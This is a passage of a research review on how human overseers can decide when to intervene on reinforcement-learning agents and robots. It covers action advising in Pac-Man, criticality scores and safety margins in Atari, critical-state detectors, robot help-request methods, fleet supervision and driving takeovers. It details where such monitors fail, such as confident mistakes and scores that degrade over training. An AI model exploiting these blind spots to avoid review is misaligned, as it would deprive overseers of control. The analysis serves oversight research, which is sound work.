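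The Pac-Man experiments used two kinds of student. The weaker one describes the maze with 16 simple features and levels off at about 2,600 points a game, while the stronger one uses seven carefully engineered features and reaches about 3,800. When teacher and student were of the same kind and used the same learning algorithm, mistake correcting worked best, followed by importance advising and then early advising. For the stronger student, early advising was no better than no advice.

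Torrey and Taylor published these results as curves. In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) retested three of the rules with a different teacher and reported the average score per game over 1,000 training games.

| Rule | Weaker student | Gain over no advice | Stronger student | Gain over no advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 1,485 | | 3,080 | |
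| Early advising | 1,910 | 425 | 3,113 | 33 |
| Importance advising | 2,027 | 542 | 3,162 | 83 |
| Mistake correcting | 2,086 | 601 | 3,430 | 350 |

Almost any advice helped the weaker student, and saving it for important steps raised the gain by about a quarter. With the stronger student, neither early nor importance advising was significantly better than no advice, but mistake correcting produced four times the gain of importance advising. A strong student already acts correctly at most important moments, so advice at those moments is wasted unless the teacher also knows that the student is about to make a mistake. The advice budget also lasted for 240 games with mistake correcting, compared with 30 with importance advising. Overseeing a competent agent is more like teaching the stronger student.

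Torrey and Taylor found that a weak teacher could help a strong student, but only by targeting mistakes. With the 16-feature teacher and the seven-feature student, mistake correcting and predictive advising improved learning, while early and importance advising had no significant effect. The students that benefited later outperformed their teacher.

Predictive advising is the most realistic of the rules that target mistakes because it does not need the student's cooperation, but it depends on good predictions. In Pac-Man, the classifier's accuracy was usually about 80% to 86%, and predictive advising came close to mistake correcting for some teacher-student pairs. When the stronger teacher tried to predict the weaker student, accuracy fell to 61% and predictive advising did slightly worse than importance advising. In Mountain Car, accuracy was between 44% and 59%, and predictive advising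 was no better than early advising in three of the four pairings. The rules also differed less from one another in that game, because its steps vary less in importance.

These results probably overstate how well the threshold rules would work in oversight. Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each pair of teacher and student and reported the best one, which an overseer of a single live run cannot do. Fachantidis and colleagues removed the need for a threshold by training the teacher to decide when to advise, and its reward for advising at a given step was the value gap. When the student announced its actions, this teacher brought the weaker student to 2,103 points, about the same as mistake correcting, but the stronger student only to 3,235. The outcome measured also differs from the one that matters in oversight. Advice during training can improve every later game, whereas stopping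 a deployed agent from deleting a storage volume saves that volume but may not teach the agent anything.

### Who should choose the moment

Torrey and Taylor limited how often the teacher could give advice, but not how long it had to watch. A human teacher saves little effort if they must examine every step to find the important ones. Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, therefore counted the situations the teacher had to examine, again using Pac-Man and the seven-feature student.

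The experiments compared rules that let the teacher choose when to give advice with rules that let the student choose when to ask for it. The strongest teacher rule, Correct Important, is the same as mistake correcting. Two of the student rules use the student's own partly trained action values. Under Ask Important, the student asks when the gap between these values is large, and under Ask Uncertain, it asks when the gap is small. Under Ask Unfamiliar, it asks when the current situation is far from the nearest one it has already met.

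After 200 games with the teacher, students under Correct Important averaged 3,055.64 points, against 2,688.03 under the next best rule. All the rules beat learning without advice, but those other than Correct Important did not differ significantly from one another. Ask Important and Ask Uncertain trigger requests under opposite conditions, so their similar results suggest that the student's own values were a poor guide to where advice would help. A teacher that corrected every mistake, important or not, used up its advice budget within ten games and did no better than the rules that let the student decide when to ask.

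Correct Important required much more of the teacher's attention than the student rules did. The teacher examined about 72,400 situations before its budget ran out, compared with about 6,400 under Ask Unfamiliar, the most demanding student rule.

Amir and colleagues then had the student and teacher jointly decide when advice was given. The student asks for attention under one of its rules, and the teacher looks and decides whether to advise. Once the teacher has stepped in, it keeps watching until the student is back on course. When the student used Ask Important and the teacher used Correct Important, scores were about the same as under constant monitoring (18.5 points higher on average). The teacher examined about 64,700 situations in total, 11% fewer than under constant monitoring. Because the teaching period lasted 140 games instead of 90, the number per game fell by more, from about 800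 to about 460.

This is a modest saving, and the student still asked at about half of all steps. Its choice of steps was better than chance, since a student that asked at random half the time learned less and took up more of the teacher's attention. Ask Uncertain and Ask Unfamiliar did worse than random asking here. A small value gap often means that the options are about equally good, so the teacher would look, find nothing important and withhold its advice. Ask Important also raised many false alarms, but the teacher could dismiss them, and it missed few important moments. A noisy score can work as the first stage of such a system if it rarely misses important moments, but this requires a low threshold and frequent checks.

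Joint initiation worked better when the student knew more. When the student had practised alone for 300 games instead of 100, joint initiation spared the teacher about 92,000 situations and lengthened the teaching period by only ten games. The student also had less left to learn by then.

In one variation, which resembles the problem of the confident mistake, Amir and colleagues trained students in a maze without power pellets, the items that let Pac-Man eat ghosts, and then put them in the normal game. Without advice, these students never learned to use the pellets, because their early training had taught them to give the pellets almost no weight. With advice, they improved quickly. Asking for advice in unfamiliar situations was more useful here than in the other experiments, because a nearby pellet was both new and important. Amir and colleagues expect the value gap to be a poor guide in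 tasks where agents can undo most of their mistakes, and expect unfamiliarity or uncertainty to work better.

*Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2020) describes another weakness of rules based on uncertainty or novelty. Both scores shrink as the student settles into a way of playing, whether or not it plays well. If the teacher is absent early on, the student may settle into a poor strategy and no longer ask for advice when the teacher arrives. The paper proposes measuring novelty only against situations in which the student has already received advice, so that practice without advice doesn't stop it from asking. A small network learns to reproduce the output of a second, fixed network for those situations alone, and a large error indicates a situation unlike any of them. In a grid maze and five simplified Atari games, this method matched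 existing ones in ordinary conditions and did much better where they tend to fail.

### Measuring criticality by replaying the game

Most of these rules take somebody's action values as the measure of importance. Grushin and colleagues wanted a standard that does not depend on such estimates, and they obtained one by simulation. Their true criticality, the expected loss from n random actions starting at step t, is

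c(t, n) = E[R | the agent follows its policy] − E[R | n random actions from step t, then the policy],

where E is an average over possible continuations and R is the total reward from step t onward. Each reward counts 1% less for every step of delay.

They considered replacing the agent's actions with the worst ones instead of random ones, but rejected this because the agent might misjudge which action is worst, making the loss look too small. They also rejected using the variance of the actions' values, because it can be higher in situations where a random action loses less. Suppose there are 21 actions, and the agent's choice is worth 100 while each of the others is worth −100. A random action then loses about 190 on average, and the variance is about 1,814. If the values are spread evenly between −100 and 100 and the agent picks the best action, a random action loses only 100 on average,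 but the variance is about 3,667.

To estimate true criticality, Grushin and colleagues play an episode up to the chosen step and save the game state. They let the agent continue for 459 steps and record its reward, ignoring later rewards because these would carry only 1% of the total weight. They then reload the saved state, replace the next n actions with random ones, return control to the agent and record the reward again. They repeat this at least ten times, until they are 95% confident that the average loss of reward is within 0.2 of the true value. Collecting the data for two games, with two agents each, took about a week on one desktop computer.

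A live monitor needs a faster measure, called proxy criticality. For an agent trained with APE-X, an algorithm that estimates action values, the proxy is the gap between the highest and lowest value. For an agent trained with A3C, which outputs action probabilities, it is the gap between the highest and lowest log-probability.

The last stage converts the proxy into a number an operator can understand. For each agent, the researchers collected 1,000 pairs of proxy and true criticality, with n ranging from 1 to 32. Most steps have a low proxy, so they chose half the pairs at random and spread the other half across the range of proxy values. For each proxy value and each n, they found the loss that 95% of cases stay below. The safety margin is the largest n for which this loss, and the loss for every smaller n, stays within a tolerance the user sets. For example, if this loss is at most 1 for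 up to four random actions but more than 1 for eight, the safety margin for a tolerance of 1 is four.

An inaccurate proxy leaves the margins valid but makes them shorter, so safe situations look dangerous. On held-out test data, the 95% bounds held in 93% to 100% of cases. Most importance scores offer less assurance. Earlier researchers usually tested a score by disturbing the agent at the highest-scoring steps and measuring the loss of reward. That test can reveal false alarms but not critical steps that the score ranks low.

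### Could supervising 5% of decisions prevent half the losses?

The headline figure of 47% is for the A3C agent in Beamrider, a game in which the player's ship shoots at enemy ships. The corresponding figure for the APE-X agent is 22%. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023) first reported both figures and worded them more carefully: in 47% and 22% of cases, the proxy just before the agent's death was among the top 5% of all values. Choosing 5% of steps at random would catch about 5% of deaths, so the proxy was four to nine times better than chance. It still missed 53% of the A3C agent's deaths and 78% of the APE-X agent's. Because the two agents used different proxies, the figures do not show whether the A3C agent was easier to supervise or had the better proxy.

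Nobody intervened in any of these games, and Grushin and colleagues list a study with human operators as future work. They left Pong out of the test because their Pong agents rarely lose a point. The result therefore comes from 100 episodes of a single game, played by agents of intermediate skill that die often enough to study. It may not hold for agents that seldom fail, the kind people are most likely to leave unattended.

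Timing is a more serious problem. The table gives average safety margins at a tolerance of 1.

| Agent | One step before death | Two steps before | Four steps before | Average over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X | 2.00 | 2.50 | 4.50 | 4.72 |
| A3C | 2.48 | 4.00 | 3.42 | 9.20 |

Four steps before death, the APE-X agent's margin was close to its average, so an operator would have had no warning. The A3C agent's margin was already well below average. But four steps last only about a quarter of a second if these agents act once every four frames, as is usual, since Atari games show 60 frames a second. A person could not understand the situation in that time, let alone change it. To support the claim about preventing losses, an experiment would have to flag the last step at which a different action could still save the ship, and show that the person then takes that action.

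There is also a difficulty in the definition. If the agent is about to steer into an enemy, random actions may be no worse than its own, and true criticality is low or even negative. For a single step, the best-minus-average gap from Huang and colleagues splits into two parts:

best − average = (best − agent's choice) + (agent's choice − average).

The first bracket is the gain from a perfect review, and the second is true criticality for one random action, so for a fixed gap, the gain from review falls as true criticality rises. At step B in the earlier example, the agent nearly always chooses well, true criticality is 4.9, and the gain from review is 0.1. At step E, the agent nearly always chooses badly, true criticality is −4.8, and the gain is 9.8.

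Grushin and colleagues acknowledge that true criticality is low when the policy is bad, but argue that the proxy is still useful in that case. An agent learns its action values and probabilities from many similar situations, and it makes a fatal move because that move worked in them. If those situations were critical, the proxy will be high in the fatal one too. This is a false alarm by their own definition, but it still directs the overseer to the right place. They cite the short margins just before death as evidence and also suggest looking for a better definition of criticality.

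The reply is reasonable for an agent that misjudges one instance of a danger it generally recognizes. It does not cover an agent that has never learned the danger, such as the Pac-Man students trained without power pellets, and the many deaths outside the top 5% may include such cases. The reply also changes what the margin means. The 95% guarantee limits the loss from random actions relative to the agent's own policy, but it does not limit the loss from following that policy, which supervision is supposed to prevent.

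### Detectors that learn to find critical moments

In *EDGE*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) train a separate model to predict an agent's final reward from the record of an episode, and treat the steps that most influence the prediction as critical. The model uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts by comparing each case with similar ones. They tested it on Atari games and simulated bodies in the physics engine MuJoCo, and used the results to find and repair weaknesses in the agents.

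*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) presents the Deep State Identifier, which needs only video of the game and the final result. One network learns to predict the result from the frames. A second network gives each frame a weight between 0 and 1. It is trained to give high weights to only a few frames, which should be enough to predict the result, while the remaining frames should be useless for predicting it.

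A step can predict the result of an episode without being a good place to intervene. In Pong, a frame in which the ball has just passed the paddle predicts the lost point perfectly, but no action can prevent the loss. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu et al., 2023) avoids this problem by learning from the effects of actions. It trains a second agent to decide at each step whether to replace the first agent's action with a random one. The second agent learns to randomize as many steps as possible without changing the expected reward, and the steps it leaves alone are the critical ones. This measure is close to true criticality, and the trained network computes it immediately. The method doesn't need access to the first agent's action values, but it needs an environment in which random actions are harmless, which is a problem for agents that work on live systems.

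Cheng and colleagues tested StateMask on ten tasks, including Pong, Connect 4 and the strategy game StarCraft II, and found that its explanations matched the agents' behaviour better than those of earlier methods. They attribute the weaker results of EDGE, one of those methods, to its model's limited capacity and errors in its reward predictions. They also note that value functions do not always reflect how much a step matters to the final reward. A successor, *RICE* (2024), reaches similar accuracy with much less training.

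Liu and colleagues tested their detector in a grid maze, where they labelled by hand the steps that seemed critical, such as picking up a key or opening a locked door. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of critical steps found, was 80%. The detector also picked up a dependency between distant steps. Its average confidence was 67% when the player opened a door without the key and 81% when the player had it. But ordinary steps received 54%, so these numbers are useful for ranking steps but not as probabilities.

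Pong has no such labels, so Liu and colleagues followed Guo and colleagues in using an attack. In games of 200 steps, they disturbed the agent's actions at the 30 states with the highest scores and measured how far its win rate fell. It fell 65 points with EDGE, 78 with the Deep State Identifier trained on one agent, and 86 with the Deep State Identifier trained on several. They then attacked agents the detector had not been trained on.

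| How the new agent differs | 30 random states | Detector trained on one agent | Detector trained on several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | −63 | −31 | −85 |
| Amount of training | −50 | −31 | −84 |
| Network design | −50 | −40 | −77 |

A detector trained on a single agent did worse than random choice on every new agent, even those that differed only in their random seed. Training on several agents solved most of the problem in Pong. A detector built for one version of an agent should therefore be tested again on the next version before anyone relies on it.

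These attacks show where a random action harms a good player, which is different from where a better action would help a poor one. The closest evidence on where better actions help comes from retraining. *RICE* used explanations of critical states to guide retraining, and reports larger improvements to trained agents than earlier methods achieved. Liu and colleagues used their detector to set how far ahead a learning agent looks when assigning credit for rewards in the game Seaquest, and its score rose from 1,987 to 4,147. However, searching for the best fixed look-ahead gave 3,937, and the results vary enough to account for the difference between the two methods. Retraining also changes the agent's behaviour in all later games, so it is weak evidence for the value of a single correction during a run.

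*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the aim of methods like these as finding the most important elements within a given sequence. That helps an analyst explain a particular lost game. But a person responsible for a thousand runs must first decide which ones to review, and ranking the steps within each run cannot help with that, because even a flawless run has steps that rank in its top 5%.

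### Scores that change as the agent learns

Even a score computed directly from the current agent can become less reliable as training continues. In *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues (2025) saved agents every 100 episodes during training and calculated the variance of their action values in plainly dangerous situations. These were a narrow gap between two cliffs in a maze and four hand-made traffic scenes on a simulated highway in which the car had few safe options.

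In each environment, five agents trained under each of two schedules for trying random actions. The fixed schedule made random actions steadily rarer, while the adaptive one did so only when the agent's average reward improved. In the maze, both groups reached about the same reward after about 1,200 episodes. The heat maps show that an agent on the fixed schedule learned that the gap was critical but later forgot this, while one on the adaptive schedule retained it. On the highway, criticality under the fixed schedule began to fall in all four scenes at around 1,000 episodes, although the agents' driving was still improving. The adaptive schedule prevented this in three scenes, and in the fourth, criticality fell after 1,500 episodes.

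An agent can therefore become better at its task while its importance score becomes worse at marking danger. The average reward does not reveal this, because the agent still takes the right action in the gap and has only stopped estimating how bad the other actions would be. If a software update or an unusual request then pushes the agent off its usual course, the monitor will not flag the danger.

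The cause is less clear. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues suggest that an agent needs varied experience of critical situations to keep judging them correctly. Both groups in the maze passed through the gap about 6,000 times, so the number of visits does not explain the difference. But the agents that forgot had chosen their actions more evenly there and had moved up and down into the cliffs more often, while those that remembered mostly moved left and right. More experience of the fatal actions evidently did not protect the agents that forgot. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues account for this with "targeted" diversity, a term that describes the result more than it explains it.

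They also warn that high variance may reflect the agent's uncertainty rather than the importance of the choice. Early in training, an agent's action values can differ widely because they are inaccurate. Some of the apparent forgetting could therefore be the loss of noise, although the danger at the maze gap was real throughout. Comparing the scores with true criticality at each stage of training would distinguish forgetting from the loss of noise, and would take little effort in a simulated maze or highway. Until someone does this for a given agent, it is unknown whether a review threshold that worked for one saved version will work for a later one.

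## Experiments with robots that ask a person for help

In most of the game experiments, a program gave the advice and was always available. The robot experiments rely on people, who may be busy when the robot asks for help and may not know the right answer. Most of these experiments use imitation learning, in which a robot learns to copy a person's demonstrations. Such a robot soon drifts into situations that the demonstrations didn't cover. In the interactive version, a person takes the controls at certain moments, and the robot adds the person's actions to its training data.

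In human-gated methods, the person decides when to intervene, so they must watch all the time. In robot-gated methods, the robot computes a score at every step and calls the person when the score passes a threshold. The person can do other work between calls but sees only the moments that trigger a call.

### Novelty, risk and a budget of calls

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot-gated method in which either of two tests can trigger a call for help. The novelty test uses five neural networks, each trained on a different random sample of the person's actions. At every step, all five propose an action, and the novelty score is the variance of their proposals. This score is used as a substitute for unfamiliarity because the networks tend to agree in familiar situations and diverge where they have no examples to copy.

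The risk test is for situations that are familiar but leave little room for error, such as moving an eating utensil close to a person's mouth. The score is

risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the estimated chance, slightly discounted for delay, that the robot completes the task if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its own policy. In a doomed state the value gap is zero, but this score is at its highest. That suits robots, because a person can often rescue a robot that cannot rescue itself.

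The user sets a budget for calls, such as 1% of steps. For that budget, ThriftyDAgger sets the novelty and risk thresholds at the 99th percentile of scores from situations the robot has already visited, and updates them after every episode. Each test gets the whole budget, so the total can reach twice the budget. In one experiment with a 1% budget, novelty triggered calls at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%.

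Control returns to the robot only when two conditions hold. The robot's proposed action must be closer to the person's than it is on average, and the risk must be below its median. The median is a much stricter limit than the 99th percentile, so the person usually keeps control for a while. This avoids rapid switching, which matters because Hoque and colleagues define the person's burden as

burden = C × (L + I),

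where C is the number of handovers to the person, L is the delay that each handover causes, and I is the number of actions the person takes each time. The budget limits only C.

The main simulated task was to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. The interactive methods all started from the same 30 demonstrations and trained for 10,000 steps with a person available. The table shows how often the trained robot then succeeded alone in 100 attempts.

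| Method | When the person takes control | Success alone | Interventions in training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | The robot predicts that its action differs from the person's | 24% | 334 | 15% |
| LazyDAgger | As above, with a stricter rule for returning control | 48% | 82 | 10% |
| HG-DAgger | The person decides | 57% | 124 | 17% |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | High novelty | 49% | 87 | 9% |
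| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | High risk | 49% | 60 | 26% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Either | 73% | 84 | 42% |

The full method did best, but some of its lead may come from having more human actions to copy. The person controlled the robot for 42% of the training steps (last column), compared with 17% when the person chose the moments. On a second simulated task, stacking blocks, ThriftyDAgger reached 52% and HG-DAgger 56%.

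Hoque and colleagues also let the trained robots call for help during 20 further attempts at the ring task, which is closer to overseeing a deployed agent. The robot that used both tests succeeded every time. The robot that used only the novelty test succeeded 18 times with 30 interventions, and the one that used only the risk test succeeded 12 times with 12 interventions. Both single-test robots had succeeded in 49% of attempts without help, so calls triggered by risk alone made little difference.

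The physical experiment used a surgical robot that had to route a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, guided only by camera images. After training, the robot succeeded alone in 12 of 15 attempts with ThriftyDAgger and 10 of 15 with HG-DAgger, a difference that could easily be chance. With help available, it succeeded in all 15 with either method. The person intervened six times with each method, but took 23 actions with ThriftyDAgger and 41 with HG-DAgger.

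### Ten people, three robots and a card game

In the user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots on the ring task. When no robot needed help, they played Concentration, a game of finding matching pairs among face-down cards. A chime signaled them to stop playing and help, and robots that needed help at the same time waited in a queue. With HG-DAgger, participants did not play the game because they had to watch all three robots and decide for themselves when to intervene.

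| Method | Interventions | Tasks the robots completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | No game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

Hoque and colleagues report that ThriftyDAgger raised human performance by 58% and robot performance by 80% over the next best method. Human performance here means the number of card pairs in the card game, which increased from 20.9 to 33.0, and not how well people helped the robots. Robot performance means the number of completed tasks, which increased from 5.1 to 9.2.

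Much of the 58% comes from having more time for the cards. Participants spent an average of 365 seconds operating robots with ThriftyDAgger and 415 with LazyDAgger, so ThriftyDAgger left them about a third more time for the cards. Fewer interruptions may explain the rest. Participants reported similar mental load and frustration with these two methods, and more of both with SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger.

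In the comparison with HG-DAgger, which matters most for oversight, people who gave the robots their full attention got fewer tasks completed than people who waited for a chime and played cards in between. The study was small and covered a single task. Participants were told to answer every call at once, so the study doesn't show how many calls a busy person would ignore.

### Mistakes that the robot cannot undo

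A robot that pushes a mug off a table cannot continue until somebody puts the mug back. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to recognize such irreversible states, from which they cannot return to their starting situations.

A person has to label examples of these states but does not have to check every one. Once a state in a recording is irreversible, all later states are too, so the person can find the first irreversible state by binary search, checking the midpoint of the recording and then the midpoint of whichever half contains the change. For 25,000 steps, this takes about 15 checks. In a maze task, about 3,260 labels covered 200,000 states.

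A classifier learns from these labels. During training, it gives any action that leads to an irreversible state a value lower than the worst ordinary outcome, so the robot learns to avoid such actions. It also makes the robot call for a reset when the estimated chance that its current state is reversible falls below 50%. In about 3 million steps of training, the robots needed 80 resets for moving a mug and 124 for inserting a peg, while earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many.

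These savings are large, but the robot calls for help only after it believes it has entered an irreversible state. It learns to avoid such states by making irreversible mistakes. That is acceptable when a simulated robot drops dozens of mugs, but it would not be if an agent deleted dozens of customer databases. Xie and colleagues also warn that if some irreversible states appear only late in training, the classifier may misjudge them and greatly delay the next call. To prevent a deletion, the classifier would have to assess the result of a proposed action before the agent takes it, even when the damage is of a kind it has never seen.

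### A threshold with a stated error rate

ThriftyDAgger's thresholds control how often the robot asks for help, but not how often it fails. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that starts from a chosen failure rate instead. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots whose plans come from a language model. The model lists four possible next steps, and a fifth option covers anything not listed. The model then gives each option a probability, and the robot keeps those above a cut-off. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

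The cut-off comes from calibration tasks for which the right option is known. Suppose there are nine such tasks, and the model gave the right option these probabilities:

0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10.

If the user accepts failure on 20% of tasks, the cut-off is the eighth highest value, 0.30, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. Suppose someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.35, both pass the cut-off and the robot asks which one to use. If the plastic bowl gets 0.80, only that option passes and the robot acts.

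The guarantee depends on the new task coming from the same source as the nine calibration tasks. If so, when all ten tasks are ranked by the probability that the right option receives, the new task is equally likely to take any of the ten places. In eight of those places the probability reaches the cut-off, so the robot keeps the right option at least 80% of the time. If the person always recognizes the right option, the robot also succeeds at least 80% of the time. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues use the lowest probability that the right option receives at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole episode.

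The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the robot then has to ask for help more often. In a kitchen task with a target of 85%, the robot asked in 67% of cases with the language model PaLM 2 and would have asked in 86% with GPT-3.5. The method also does not detect confident mistakes. If the model gives the metal bowl a probability of 0.95, the robot puts it in the microwave without asking, and the mistake counts toward the 20% of failures that the user accepted, with the same weight as a misplaced apple even if it starts a fire.

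It also assumes that new tasks resemble the calibration tasks, that people answer correctly, and that the robot can carry out the chosen plan. The last assumption failed in the kitchen, where the robot chose a correct plan in 87% of cases but completed only 76% of the tasks. In a sorting task with several steps and a target of 75%, the robot completed 74%, compared with 38% without help. It asked for less help than an uncalibrated method with the same planning success, but still asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so ordinary work may need fewer questions.

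### Which signals pick the right moments

In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) compared several signals directly. Their robot models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, and consult stored demonstrations as they work. The researchers trained a small network to predict how far the model's next action would be from an expert's. When the predicted difference is too large, an expert supplies the action.

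To choose the threshold, they ran calibration tasks at each candidate value and counted the failures. From the values that met the target failure rate with high statistical confidence, they chose the one that needed the least help. They set thresholds for visual distance and entropy in the same way. The table gives averages for one model over four sets of simulated tasks.

| When the robot asks | Decisions handed over | Success |
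|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 62.8% |
| At random | 49.0% | 65.5% |
| The scene looks unlike the stored demonstrations | 59.6% | 68.1% |
| The entropy of its action probabilities is high | 59.1% | 70.2% |
| The predicted error of its action is high | 49.0% | 72.0% |

Choosing the right moments to ask for help raised success more than asking more often did. Random requests for half of all actions raised success by less than three points, and slightly lowered it on one set of tasks. Requests based on predicted error raised it by nine points with the same amount of help. Visual novelty was the weakest of the three signals, perhaps because an unfamiliar scene does not always cause a mistake. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) addresses this weakness with a second model that discards harmless anomalies before the system reports a failure.

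Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, compared their method, AIM, with ensemble disagreement and ThriftyDAgger in a driving simulator. AIM learns a score that is high where the robot's action would differ from the expert's. Each method could use up to 2,000 steps of expert help in training. The trained agents then completed 82% of test drives with AIM, 60% with ensemble disagreement alone and 58% with ThriftyDAgger. In one example, the car in front swerved and the expert intervened, but the ensemble did not disagree. In another, the ensemble's disagreement triggered a request for help on a curve that the agent could already handle.

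Predicting the difference from an expert thus worked best in both comparisons, yet SafeDAgger relies on the same idea and did worst in the 2021 experiments. AIM's results suggest this may be because looking ahead matters more than comparing actions at a single step. AIM also learns to raise its score at steps that lead toward a later disagreement, so that it can ask for help before the mistake. When Cai and colleagues removed this part, success fell from 82% to 57%, about the level of ThriftyDAgger.

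The evidence favours learned predictions of error over novelty or ensemble disagreement, and novelty combined with risk over either alone. The evidence for irreversibility is weaker because Xie and colleagues compared their rule with other ways of requesting resets, not with these signals. In every paper, the researchers' own method performed best, and ThriftyDAgger ranked first in 2021 but last among the robot-gated methods in the later driving test. Both newer comparisons also used trained programs as experts. A network that predicts error needs many examples of expert actions, which are harder to collect from people, and it may miss mistakes of a kind not in those examples.

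### Whether the help would work

Even when a robot's error can be predicted accurately, a person may not be able to do better. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) therefore trained an alert policy to take the likely effect of help into account. They used 134 recorded missions in which simulated robots explored tunnels with human help. They rewarded the policy for exploration and for alerts that led to progress, and penalized it for alerts that proved unnecessary. The policy also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after a person intervened.

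Twenty people, most of them novices, then supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors in three ten-minute sessions. They could guide it by placing waypoints on a map, and had to check a stream of objects it had detected. One session had no alerts. In another, fixed rules triggered alerts, for example when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds. In the third, the learned policy triggered them.

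| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | None | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy produced more exploration with fewer interruptions. Participants said that alerts helped most when they were focused on the other task. They didn't trust the robot more with the learned policy than with the fixed rules, or rate its alerts as more useful.

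A robot that makes progress after an alert might have recovered without help. To test this, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 randomly chosen situations in simulation, with and without an intervention. The robot explored an average of 7.7 m² more with help. This comparison comes close to measuring the value of a review directly, although the replays used a model of human operators that always responded immediately.

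People's corrections are less reliable than those of the expert programs. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of operating robots supervised simulated ones during training, and tended to step in when progress stalled. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, judged by estimates of the best achievable outcome. Some of these actions may have differed little from the robot's, so the figures don't measure how much harm the worse ones did. But they show that the chance of a successful correction, c in the formula for the value of review, can be far below the 1 that most of these experiments assume.

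### One person and many robots

When several robots need help, the person also has to decide which one to help first. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Fleet-DAgger*. Companies already face it with warehouse robots and remotely assisted vehicles. Their system gives each robot a priority score and sends the next free person to the robot with the highest score. They judge it by the return on human effort, which is the fleet's total reward divided by the time people spend helping, adjusted for the numbers of robots and people.

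Their preferred rule helps robots that have stopped working first, then those with high uncertainty, then those at risk of getting stuck. Early in training, however, it leaves stopped robots idle, because a person's time is better spent demonstrating the task than resetting robots that will soon fail again. The researchers ran tests with 100 simulated robots, and with four real arms and two remote operators. The rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives, where return is reward relative to the human time used. If a fleet's reward and its use of human time both halve, its return stays about the same, so the measure suits a warehouse better than work in which a single failure is intolerable.

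Learning from each intervention can reduce how often robots need help. *ARMADA* (2025) combines automatic failure detection with shared control of several robots. After two rounds of further training, its rate of human intervention had fallen by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for an earlier method called Sirius. ARMADA needed more help than Sirius in the first round, so it had more room to improve.

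An operator can help only one robot at a time, so how many robots one person can supervise depends on whether several robots need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates the operator's workload from measurements of a single robot on four tasks. With ten robots, one operator would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. The paper cautions that these averages don't limit how many robots could call for help at once. If the robots failed independently, two or more would need the operator simultaneously about 4% of the time on the most demanding task. But robots in a fleet often run the same policy, so a change in lighting or a faulty update could make all ten call together.

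## Takeovers in automated driving

A robot arm can usually wait while its operator finishes something else, but a car on a motorway covers about 30 metres every second, so whoever takes over must understand the traffic and act before the danger arrives. Cars also provide evidence that laboratory robots cannot, because instruments have recorded many thousands of interventions by ordinary drivers on public roads.

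### Who is watching the road

With partial automation, known as Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and remains responsible. Drivers take over whenever they see fit, usually without being prompted. A warning helps only if it points to a danger they have missed. A second or two of notice may be enough, since they should already be looking at the road. They would soon ignore a system that warned them every few minutes.

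With conditional automation, or Level 3, the driver may read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request. The car therefore has to detect danger by itself, early enough for the driver to put the book down, look around and react. Missing a danger is much worse than at Level 2, where the driver is still watching the road.

A driverless car can request advice from a remote human assistant over a mobile network. It must keep its passengers safe until a reply arrives, so it needs to detect situations it can't interpret while it can still slow down or stop. The assistant can help a stationary car get past an obstacle but can do little to prevent an imminent collision.

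Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) point out in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* that drivers find it harder to stay attentive the longer they go without having to intervene. Better automation therefore does not make takeovers easier, which is an example of Bainbridge's irony of automation.

### What a disengagement records

Much of the research on predicting takeovers uses disengagements, the moments when an automated driving system switches off or hands back control. Companies that test self-driving cars in California have for years had to report their disengagements to the state. Many of these are unrelated to any mistake by the car, so the counts are a poor measure of how well the cars drive.

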